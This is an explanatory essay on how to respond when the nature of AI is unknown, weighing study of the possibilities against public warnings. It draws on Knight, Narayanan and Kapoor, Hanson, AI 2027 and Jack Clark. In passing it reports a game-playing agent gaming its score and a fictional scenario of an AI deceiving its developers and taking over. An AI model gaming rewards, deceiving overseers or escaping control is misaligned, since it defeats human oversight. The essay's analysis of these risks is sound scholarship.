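# Study the possibilities or sound the alarm: how to respond when the nature of a technology is unknown

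## What it means not to know the nature of a technology

The nature of a technology is the kind of thing it is, such as a tool, something like an institution, or an agent with goals of its own. This is clear for most inventions, such as a better battery. Occasionally, however, a technology's makers, users and critics cannot agree on what it is, and what they should do depends on the answer. People commonly respond either by listing what the technology might be and studying each possibility, or by treating their ignorance as a reason to warn the public.

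Artificial intelligence (AI) is the main current example of a technology whose nature is unknown. Engineers train the leading AI systems on large amounts of data instead of writing rules for their behavior, so even the builders learn much of what a system can do by testing it afterwards. What kind of thing these systems are is a separate question from how soon they will reach a given ability or how widely people will use them.

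### Three kinds of not knowing

Most discussions of the subject start from a distinction that the American economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. People can measure it when they can group similar cases and count the results. A champagne producer, for example, does not know which bottles will burst in the cellar, but knows that a nearly constant share will, and can plan for the loss as a fixed cost, like labor.

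AI research has some known odds too. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives models a large set of tasks and rates each task by how long it takes a human expert. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that at the start of 2026, the leading model on METR's software tasks succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a human engineer around five hours. This success rate is a frequency, like the share of burst bottles, and it holds for tasks resembling those in the set but may not hold at all for others. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google report about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

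In other situations people can name the possible outcomes but can't assign odds to them. Frank Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The owner can do calculations about whether the extension will pay, but the final judgment is an estimate, and there are too few comparable decisions to show how often such estimates are wrong. The AI equivalent is whether people will lose control of a very capable system. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes much the same point. Car insurers can count past accidents and poker players have an exact model of the deck, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable record or model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

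Knight himself doubted that the distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty is useful to someone who has to act. A person who knows only that an urn contains red and black balls must bet as though the chances were even, and in a single, isolated decision it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. This is a problem for the view that unmeasurable odds always call for special treatment, because advanced AI will arrive only once. The distinction still matters for two reasons. An insurer can spread the risk of fire over thousands of houses, but the risk from a technology that arrives only once can't be spread in this way. People also have little reason to accept someone else's probability if it isn't based on counted cases, which matters a great deal when the decision is collective.

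Finally, there are outcomes that nobody has thought of. A family planning a holiday may allow for rain, illness and lost luggage, and then find that ash from an Icelandic volcano has closed the airports. Knight added, almost as an afterthought, a factor for occurrences so unexpected that failing to foresee them can hardly be called an error of judgment. A small example from AI is Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, "Sydney", which began to behave erratically in long conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the developers had evidently not expected conversations to last more than a handful of turns. Better odds would not have helped the developers, because this event was not among the outcomes they were considering, and any method that begins with a list of possible outcomes has the same problem.

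Policy analysts have a term for situations in which several of these difficulties occur together. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the research institute RAND, define deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

- the models that describe how the main forces at work relate to one another;
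- the probabilities to put on the key variables in those models;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

AI meets all of these conditions. Some people model its effects as a slow spread through firms and institutions, and others as a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. The probabilities are as described above. People also differ in their values. Some regard human extinction as immeasurably worse than any other disaster because it would also rule out all future lives, and others do not.

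Because this definition covers what parties "cannot agree on", a group can be deeply uncertain even when each party feels quite sure of its own model. Asking for more numbers may not help. Lempert and colleagues expect contending parties to choose whichever probabilities best support the policy they already prefer. They also warn that factors hard to imagine from today's experience may dominate the long-term future, so even an agreed set of models could leave out the one that matters.

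### What kind of thing AI might be

*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) reduces the dispute to whether AI is normal. This question has three main possible answers.

One view is that AI is an **ordinary general-purpose technology**, like electricity or the internet. It predicts that AI's effects will be very large but will take decades to work through the economy, and that people and institutions will stay in control. Narayanan and Kapoor, its best-known proponents, call AI a "normal" technology, though Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, still puts it on the scale of the industrial revolution.

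**A disruptive but controllable technology.** AI may far exceed human performance and change society faster than electricity did, while its developers still keep it serving human purposes. One example is Microsoft's "Humanist Superintelligence" program, which *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes as aiming to exceed human ability by a wide margin while tying the technology to a clear purpose.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought concerned with alignment, the problem of giving an AI system goals compatible with human ones. According to this school, if a superintelligent system is switched on before researchers have solved that problem, nobody will be able to regain control of it or change its goals.

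These answers are partly comparisons, which can mislead. Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that both the panic about rogue synthetic minds and the utopian hype rest on broken metaphors that misdirect public concern and distort law. The choice of words has also become political. In September 2026, President Trump urged the United Nations General Assembly to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

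The answer can also change over time. Narayanan argues that the normal-technology view is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. So someone could think that AI is an ordinary technology today but might not be one later.

### Why the kind is harder to settle than the date

Forecasts about dates can be corrected because they can fail publicly. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks of about 24 hours. A model released weeks later was estimated to do so at tasks of about 12 hours, and by March Cotra was calling the forecast much too conservative. The estimate was noisy (the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours), but everyone could see the direction of the error and roughly how large it was. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally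 Correct* (Williams, 2026) gives a starker example from a 2022 tournament, in which forecasters with proven records put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%. An AI system did so in July 2025.

No comparable measure exists for what AI is. When a model finishes a long task alone, one observer sees a better tool and another sees an early sign of independent agency. Knight's account of prediction helps explain the difficulty. To infer how something will behave, a person must first know what things are involved and then in what circumstances they will act. A forecaster uses the kind of thing to decide which past cases are relevant. If the kind is unknown, there is no agreed group of cases to count, and so no way to calculate odds. Even a forecast of dates implicitly assumes an answer, because anyone who extends a trend line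 assumes that the technology will remain the same kind of thing.

Mistakes about the kind of technology also do more harm than mistakes about the date, because they may lead people to prepare in the wrong direction rather than just too early or too late. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of limiting who can obtain powerful AI, which might help to contain a superintelligence but concentrates the market and makes the ordinary harms worse if AI is a normal technology. Releasing models openly builds resilience if AI is a normal technology, but risks letting an uncontrollable system loose if AI becomes superintelligent. Compromise does not work well here. A government torn between 2030 and 2050 can sensibly plan for 2040, but there is nothing halfway between a tool and an agent for it to plan for. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, likewise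 think a middle ground between their view and forecasts of imminent superintelligence is hard to find.

The two questions overlap. Williams observes that the best sceptical arguments dispute how fast and how far AI will go, but not the predicted direction. Where that is true, an apparent disagreement about the nature of AI is really about its pace and extent, and evidence could narrow it.

### Three acts that people call alarm

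"Sounding the alarm" covers at least three different acts, and arguments for one of them often get used to support another.

The mildest response to not knowing the nature of a technology is to say so publicly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that not knowing is itself a reason to speak up.

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, went further and asked for precautions, backing calls to slow AI development. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suspect that the executives' motives may be self-serving but still think dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

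Campaigning for a halt is the most demanding of the three. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute coordinated an open letter calling for a public and verifiable pause on giant AI experiments. *Pathways to AGI* recounts that by late 2025 the institute's "Statement on Superintelligence" called for a prohibition instead of a pause.

Real alarms do not always fit neatly into one category. Smith (2026) writes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that to "pace the frontier" can mean slowing AI progress or pausing it in current debates, so people can use the same slogan to call for a precaution or a halt. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026, he warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade" (quoted in Sinha). He was predicting danger, which goes well beyond admitting ignorance but does not amount to demanding a particular policy.

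Sounding the alarm by admitting ignorance hardly gets in the way of study, since the admission can be a research result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026 by evaluators with unusually close access to the company, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It reported that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remained significantly uncertain. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Evaluators who depend on a company for access may therefore be able to announce their uncertainty without being able to show the public the evidence behind it.

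Precautions can help or hinder research into a technology. A duty to report accidents gives researchers more information. But if a rule restricted advanced models to a few companies, only those companies' staff would have the deep access that safety research needs, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out.

A campaign for a halt conflicts with study much more directly. Campaigners have to persuade the public that the next system is too dangerous to build, but how dangerous it would be is a large part of what researchers wanted to find out. If the campaign succeeds, nobody gets to examine that system. Campaigners who have staked their reputation on a ban may also find it hard to report reassuring evidence. Supporters of a halt can reasonably reply that if loss of control is irreversible, nobody will be able to finish the study after a system escapes. They can add that a ban on large new training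 runs would leave existing models available for research. That narrows the conflict to what people could learn only by building a more capable system, but this knowledge may be what settles what kind of thing AI is.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

On November 20, 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. The same day, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The proof runs to roughly 17 million lines of code, and two organizations that specialize in computer-checked mathematics endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann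 hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Yet when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). People with very different views about the nature of AI can all find support in the events of that month. They may not have long to debate them, because Williams estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled every three to four months since 2024. At that rate, researchers who begin a one-year study of today's models will publish it when the newest models can handle tasks eight to sixteen times as long.

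## The case for listing the possibilities and studying each

Fast progress makes a year of research look like a luxury. Many scholars still think that research should come before alarm when nobody knows what a technology is, mainly because of the damage that a confident wrong answer can do. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People do not know what kind of thing the technology is.
2. Measures that help under one answer can do harm under another.
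3. A public warning that assumes one answer may therefore send people in the wrong direction.
4. Study costs little, and people can change its course later.
5. So people should list the possible answers and study each before committing themselves to any of them.

Few people dispute that the place to start is the question of what kind of technology AI is. *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an Ezra Klein Show interview with Narayanan, put that question at the center of the American debate.

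A measure that helps if AI is one kind of thing can do harm if it is another. Suppose a developer wants to stop criminals from using a chatbot to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving away their passwords. If the chatbot is something like a trustworthy colleague, it makes sense to let it see the user's search history and other personal data so that it can judge the user's intentions. If it is a tool, that access is a security hole, because an attacker who got into the chatbot could steal the data. Engineers normally give a program only the access it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor, who discuss this case in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, would instead put the main defenses in email filters and web browsers. Individuals also make choices that depend on what AI turns out to be. Narayanan told a machine-learning conference in July 2026 that someone who expects AI to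 replace all workers within a few years might rush to make money before their skills lose value. If AI amplifies skilled people instead, that person will have missed perhaps the best time in history to learn.

The step about warnings is weaker than it looks, because it only counts against warnings based on an assumption about what AI is, such as a prediction that AI will escape control. By Sinha's count, safety fears have taken over public discussion of AI at least once a year since the 2023 letter calling for a pause. If those fears rest on a wrong picture of AI, each round uses up attention that lawmakers could have given to other problems. But this objection doesn't apply to someone who tells the public that nobody knows what AI is, since that person hasn't assumed anything about it.

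The case for study therefore depends mostly on the claim that study takes little money or time and can be reversed. If it took as much of either as a ban, or closed off as many options, there would be little reason to prefer it.

### Hanson's case for waiting

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, goes further than most and would postpone much of the study too. In a September 2019 interview, published as *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, the research group AI Impacts asked him whether it was worth putting significant effort into reducing the risks of advanced AI. He replied that AI would deserve a fair bit of effort at some point, but that it was probably not yet time.

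Hanson's main reason is that people will know more later. In 2019 nobody could say what structure advanced AI would have, how it would fit into the economy or on what terms people would buy it. Money and talent also have other uses, and people can save resources now and use them when the problem is clearer. Hanson adds that useful work on future problems usually needs a concrete design. Engineers planning a nuclear power plant imagine failures that never happen by going through an actual plan and asking what follows if a particular pipe bursts or strut breaks. They couldn't do this with an abstract description of a power plant. He also feared that early public worry would make people dismiss later warnings.

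To show how early effort can miss, Hanson imagines asking people in the year 1000 to deal with today's problems, such as nuclear war, social media addiction and police intrusions on privacy. Training experts on nuclear war then would have been absurd. He concludes that people should build up a research field only when the time it takes to build roughly matches the time left until they need it. The comparison works well against preparing centuries ahead, but it depends on the gap being that long. Physicists started to worry about nuclear weapons in 1939, only six years before the first ones were used.

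Hanson grants one exception, for a technology that arrives suddenly and fully formed. People could influence it only beforehand, and since they wouldn't know the date, they would have to start at once. In his example, AI takes two centuries on average to arrive. If it depends on a single breakthrough that is equally likely in any year, its chance of arriving is 1 in 200 each year, or about 2.5% over five years, which Hanson agrees is high enough to justify doing something. If it depends on thousands of small improvements, the time it takes might vary by only about 10% either way, so its chance of arriving within five years is close to zero.

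Hanson expects small improvements, because that is how most innovation works. The best locomotives, for example, got faster and more efficient along a fairly smooth curve, and the most-cited papers in any field account for only a small share of all citations. Panickssery (2023), in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, quotes a later article in which Hanson put the chance of a sudden takeover by a self-improving AI at much less than 1%. Such a takeover would need an advance that is unusually large, improves almost every ability and stays secret within one project for a long time. Each of these is rare, and Hanson thinks the combination is much rarer. But as the reader Vasco Grilo commented, size and breadth probably go together, since an AI that could improve itself would also advance quickly, and this would make the combination more likely than it sounds.

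### Hanson's century, seven years on

Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. That now looks much too long. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. The question was about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert's forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, only about 30 years after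 Hanson's interview.

Others expect superintelligence far sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, sees a substantial chance, though below 50%, that developers will build it in 2027. Some economists are unconvinced. Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which has long been predicted to be 20 years away. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly.

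Hanson's method probably explains why he was so far off. He distrusted researchers' answers to broad questions about when AI will arrive, and preferred to ask specialists how far their own area had come in the past 20 years and extend that pace into the future. He said this works only while the tools, people and incentives in a field stay similar. All three have changed a great deal since 2019.

Much of Hanson's reasoning still holds on a shorter timeline, but the advice reverses, and by his own tests the time for study has come. He may still be right that AI will not arrive in one leap, since smooth progress can also be fast. But engineers now have concrete systems to study, and a field that takes ten years to build is already late if human-level AI is ten or twenty years away. In 2019 Hanson said he would be very surprised to find anyone with broad experience of AI who thought it was almost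 there. Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, was predicting a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

### Making policy while the experts disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor share some of Hanson's doubts about preparing far ahead. They compare the present to the dawn of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would look like but could not have predicted computers. A review of their essay in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, concludes from this that anything people do today to prepare for superintelligence will turn out to be misdirected. Unlike Hanson, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to start work now.

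They expect the disagreement about AI to last, so governments can't wait for a consensus. The two camps hardened in 2024 during the fight over California's AI safety bill, and they disagree about both what counts as good evidence and what it shows. The standard way to choose a policy without a consensus is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each policy and pick the one with the highest total.

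Narayanan and Kapoor reject this method for AI. Besides the lack of comparable past cases, they point out that the consequences of each policy are uncertain in direction as well as size. Restricting powerful models to a few companies might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also make one more likely, because a single flaw could then affect every service that relied on the same model. The calculation also leaves out legitimacy. A license requirement for AI developers and a grant for better cyber defenses might get the same score, but the license requirement limits people's freedom based on a belief that many of them reasonably reject. Narayanan and Kapoor think a liberal state should avoid doing this.

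Forecasters still estimate AI's risks despite the uncertainty about its nature. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters consider a major harmful event caused by AI more likely than not by 2050. For many questions, respondents estimated the risk under particular scenarios of AI progress. Comparing their answers shows how much extra danger they attribute to fast progress, which is informative even to someone who distrusts the absolute numbers. Policies also imply probabilities, even when nobody states them. A government that encourages companies to release powerful models openly is acting as though it thinks loss of control is unlikely.

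Narayanan and Kapoor do not favor a compromise between the camps, just as they do not favor calculation. In their guide to the essay, they explain that each camp has its own coherent account of how technology changes society, so a mixture of the two risks contradicting itself. They accept that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong. But some dangerous systems may fall between a tool and an independent agent. In a comment on Panickssery's post, Geoffrey Miller describes an AI that a government orders to weaken an enemy's ability to attack. The AI has no ambitions of its own, but it follows the order literally and disables dams, power plants and traffic control, killing millions. Neither a policy designed for a mere tool nor one designed for a rebellious superintelligence would cover this case.

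#### Reducing uncertainty as a goal

Narayanan and Kapoor favor research because they think it can resolve the uncertainty about some risks, though not others. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss. The 2% reflected imprecise measurements, and better ones settled the question. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade depends on events that have not happened yet, so no amount of observation will remove that uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor group catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system does enormous harm by acting against its makers' intentions, with the asteroid. The true risk may be zero, and research could help show whether it is.

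The comparison with an asteroid is only partly right. Astronomers were measuring an object whose path did not depend on what anyone did next, while the danger from AI depends partly on what companies decide to build and what governments allow. Some of the uncertainty will therefore remain however good the research is.

Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. One way is to fund neglected research, such as studies of how criminals use AI. The existing AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it includes only cases that journalists chose to cover. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend joint studies by researchers from opposing camps. Research funding suits a divided field because the camps can compromise on it more easily than on most AI policies.

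Research alone won't reveal how people use AI or how often it fails, so governments may have to require companies to disclose this information. Officials can also tell researchers what evidence would help them decide. Several policy bodies have done so by requesting studies of "marginal risk", which compare the dangers of openly available models with those of proprietary ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would also judge every AI policy partly by its effect on knowledge. For example, open models allow more researchers to look for dangers, while proprietary models may make it easier to monitor what people do with them.

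#### Measures that help whatever AI is

Because even good research will leave some uncertainty, Narayanan and Kapoor build their policy around resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb a shock and keep working. They sort resilience measures into four groups:

| Aim | Examples | Effect if AI becomes superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labor markets | Still helps |
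| Build the capacity to respond | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical expertise in government, international cooperation | Still helps |
| Put specific safeguards in place | Early warning systems, accident reporting, protection for whistleblowers | Still helps |
| Spread AI and its oversight widely | Open model releases, more competition, several regulators instead of one | May make the system harder to control |

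Robust measures do acceptably well whichever possibility is true. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend spreading AI widely, but cautiously and while staying ready to change policy if AI starts to develop differently. This recommendation departs from the argument for keeping options open, because nobody can recall a powerful model once thousands of people have downloaded it, whereas a government can reverse a competition policy or abolish a regulator. Someone who is unsure what AI is therefore has a good reason to adopt the robust measures and hold back on open releases of the most capable models.

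Narayanan and Kapoor expect even the robust policies, which are relatively easy and which both camps can support, to be a huge challenge in practice. If governments can't manage those, they see little hope for the radical measures favored by people who expect superintelligence soon.

### How scenario exercises work

A list of possibilities isn't much use until someone works out what each would involve. Planners often do this by writing scenarios, which are detailed accounts of how the future might go. In a common version, the participants start with a decision they have to make, list the forces that could affect it and pick two that are both important and uncertain. For AI, these might be how fast the technology improves and whether its developers can control it. Combining fast or slow progress with good or poor control gives four futures. The participants write a story about each, test their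 plans against all four and note early signs that would show which one is coming true.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) instead wrote out the future they considered most likely, as concretely as they could. They researched the main uncertainties separately, including when AI will be able to do programmers' work, how much it will then speed up AI research and what goals AI agents will have. They also drew on trends, war games and comments from experts. They wrote the story one period at a time, beginning with the months up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again.

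In the finished story, a fictional American company uses AI to accelerate its own research, so each new system arrives sooner than the last. In 2027 its staff find evidence that their latest system is deceiving them, while a Chinese competitor is only months behind. The story then has two endings. In the "race" ending, the company continues, and AI systems eventually take over and wipe out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, it abandons the suspect system for ones that people can monitor more easily. Humanity survives, though a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

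Writing the story out makes it easier to find where people disagree. A critic can accept that AI will speed up research but deny that it will develop goals of its own, and then see which later events no longer follow. Kokotajlo and colleagues invited such criticism by offering prizes for the best alternative scenarios. But both of their endings begin from roughly the same premises, so the exercise examines one view of AI in depth instead of comparing several. Vivid detail can also make a scenario look more certain than it is. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median estimates had been somewhat later.

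Narayanan and Kapoor decline to write scenarios. When members of the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would be much like 2025. Pressed about 2035 or 2045, they replied that human and political choices leave radically different futures open. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to an essay that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about what 2026 would be like. Its predictions about the technology proved very accurate, but its predictions about AI's social effects were mostly wrong, even about the direction of change. This is only one forecaster's record, but it suggests that scenarios are a better guide to what AI will be able to do than to how people will respond.

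Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, reviews methods ranging from novels to expert surveys and finds none that reliably predicts the future of AI. The methods are useful because they widen the range of futures people consider and give people a shared language for discussing them. Avin sees the most promise in workshops and role-plays, in which people with different expertise work through events together. He also warns that people tend to focus on the extremes of utopia and catastrophe, leaving the many possibilities in between unexplored.

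A method that takes less work is to skip the story and ask people what they would expect if certain things happened. METR (2025) did this in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would change, under several hypothetical scenarios. People often confuse disputes about what AI will be able to do with disputes about what would follow if it could, and questions like these can separate them. A sample of eighteen people is enough to find such disagreements but too small to show how common they are.

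### When study turns into delay

Studying the possibilities first keeps options open only if those options are still available when the study ends. Companies keep building and selling AI while researchers work, so deciding to study first also means letting that continue. AI can advance a lot even while a survey is open. When the Forecasting Research Institute panel's survey opened on April 20, 2026, the best AI model could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes recording a video about why many experts had come to expect human-level AI later than before. By the time he published it, opinion was already shifting back toward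 earlier dates.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, criticizes that paper and argues that the urgent need for better governance and alignment research cannot be overstated, given how different AI may be from earlier technologies.

Calls for research can also be dishonest. In January 1954, after several studies had linked smoking to cancer, American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They disputed the evidence and promised to pay for research into smoking and health. They kept calling the question open for decades, even after the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The cigarette maker Brown & Williamson described the strategy in a 1969 internal memo with the words "Doubt is our product."

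An AI company that wanted to delay regulation could do the same, and it would hardly need to manufacture doubt, because experts really disagree about AI. Avin notes that disagreement among experts can paralyze an audience and that others can exploit this.

Defenders of study can answer that the tobacco companies abused research. They paid for studies in which they had a stake and denied findings that independent scientists had already established. The remedy is research by people who don't profit from the answer, with questions fixed in advance and results published whatever they are. This reply is fair but hard to put into practice for AI, because the companies decide who gets to examine their most advanced systems and, as with METR's assessment of Anthropic, how much of the evidence the public sees. Transparency rules would have to come before the research, or at least alongside it.

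People who favor study can also point out that accident reporting, whistleblower protection and better cyber defenses can all go ahead while researchers argue about what AI is. The tobacco companies, in contrast, offered research as a substitute for action. A simple way to tell honest calls for study from delaying tactics may be to ask what else the person is willing to support in the meantime.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does good or harm when people put it to use, and that many steps lie between a laboratory breakthrough and its effects on society. Self-driving cars, for example, took more than two decades to develop because developers had to show that each version was safe enough before letting it drive in harder conditions. If that is typical, rapid progress in the laboratory still leaves time for study. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulation would be harder if people adopted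 AI so quickly that regulators could not step in before it was too late, so they recommend tracking adoption.

This reply won't persuade anyone who fears losing control of an AI system while its developers are still building or testing it. It holds only if AI stays where it is until people decide to use it, which is true of a tool but may not be true of an agent with its own goals. So the reply depends on an answer to the question the research is supposed to settle.

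Hanson's safeguard is to have some people asking whether the time has come to work on a problem, even while it is still too early to do so. He told AI Impacts that a dozen might be enough. He also suggested a tracking system that would alert people when AI was getting close. Narayanan and Kapoor are now working on something similar. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system that reports when agents have become capable enough to transform particular fields. People on both sides could use such a system without agreeing on what AI is, because it measures what AI can do now. But the team running it would still have to notice the change in time, and Mowshowitz argues that a good plan can neither assume that the crucial events will come after 2027 nor fail if they do.

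## The case that not knowing is itself a reason to warn the public

Some people who build AI think their own ignorance about it is reason enough to warn the public now, without waiting for a tracking system to trigger an alarm. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a 2025 talk at a conference in Berkeley, California, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that he was "deeply afraid". He was afraid because nobody understood the systems well enough to say that AI wouldn't end badly, though he did not claim to know that it would. He thought people in the field should tell the public this.

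### Clark's argument

Clark began by describing a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds only clothes piled on a chair. He said that with AI, people have turned on the light and found real creatures, and that many people would like to turn the light off and go back to sleep.

Developers grow AI systems more than they design them. They set the conditions for training, and the resulting system is more complex than anything they could have planned. Each time they grow a larger system, their tests show that it can do more. Clark saw no technical obstacle that would stop this, and AI companies had spent tens of billions of dollars that year betting that it would continue.

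The systems also do things their makers never intended. In 2016, when Clark and Dario Amodei both worked at OpenAI, they described an AI that was learning to play a boat-racing video game. It scored points by circling through the same target over and over, hitting walls and catching fire, and never finished the race. Clark thinks language models have the same problem, because developers still train them towards a score that only roughly matches what people want. AI has also begun to write some of the code for its successors. Clark did not believe that any system yet thought about how it would like its own design to change, but he could not rule out that a future one would.

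He concluded that people who work on AI should share their worries with far more of the public, then listen to labor groups, social groups and religious leaders before settling on a policy. He also urged the public to force companies like his own to disclose what they know. He said people who worry about jobs should demand economic data, and people who worry about misaligned AI should demand details of how the systems misbehave. He did not ask for a halt, and he said he was optimistic about getting AI to work for people.

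The talk mixes two warnings, and one is much better supported than the other. Clark's admission that he cannot rule out things going badly follows from what he describes. But he also told his audience that AI is "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and that anyone who disbelieves in the creature is guaranteed to lose. This second warning depends on a claim about what AI is, which unpredictability doesn't establish, since the weather is hard to predict too. In a later note, Clark said his fears and policy ideas do not depend on whether AI is self-aware, only on its being something its makers can neither fully explain nor predict. That is a firmer basis, and it is enough to support the disclosure he asks for. Disclosure would be useful even if AI turned out to be an ordinary tool, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor, who think it is one, also want transparency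 rules.

Even a warning this mild, which asks only for openness, may help bring about a ban or a bad law. Clark himself expected that far more drastic policies would become possible once ordinary people joined the conversation, because a public crisis helps politicians justify ambitious measures.

### The charge of fear-mongering

Within days of the talk's publication, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company bends regulation to its own advantage, for example by backing rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he said were damaging startups. Amodei replied later that month that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no reason to hurt them. He added that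 SB 53, the California transparency law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

The exemption answers the complaint about startups quite well, but it doesn't remove the wider suspicion, because a company can profit from fear in other ways. An AI company that calls its product frighteningly powerful is also advertising it, whereas a car maker that admitted it didn't understand its own brakes would lose customers.

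A bad motive would not make Clark's claims false, but it matters more here than for most warnings because the public can't independently check how well Anthropic understands its own systems. Forced disclosure is the natural remedy, since people who can see the evidence don't need to trust the person describing it. Anthropic's own practice has been mixed. It let METR's evaluators in but kept most of their best evidence from the public.

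### Giving the bad forecast more weight

Someone who trusts neither the companies nor their critics can still treat disagreement among experts as a reason for concern. An essay in the online magazine UnHerd discusses what an educated person in the early 1930s should have believed about atomic energy. The chemist Frederick Soddy had argued since 1909 that splitting the nucleus could release enough energy to power cities or destroy them. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, called the idea of using it as a source of power "moonshine". A layperson couldn't tell who was right, and the essay concludes that they should have been uncertain and therefore a bit scared. It describes the same situation in AI, where Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn of human extinction while Yann LeCun, who pioneered the underlying methods with them, calls the idea "preposterously ridiculous".

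The example is persuasive partly because readers know how it ended. A fairer test would also count the times when eminent scientists disagreed about a possible catastrophe and it didn't happen. But the essay's claim is modest. Its writer thinks AI will probably do more good than harm, and argues only that nobody has enough justified confidence to be calm.

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas went further. According to *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014), scholars generally regard his book *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) as the theoretical foundation of the precautionary principle. Jonas held that, as a rule, people should give "the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss", because the stakes of modern technology are enormous and people are bad at predicting what it will do. The rule needs both reasons, since people could rely on good forecasts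 even if the stakes were high, and could simply try the technology if the stakes were low.

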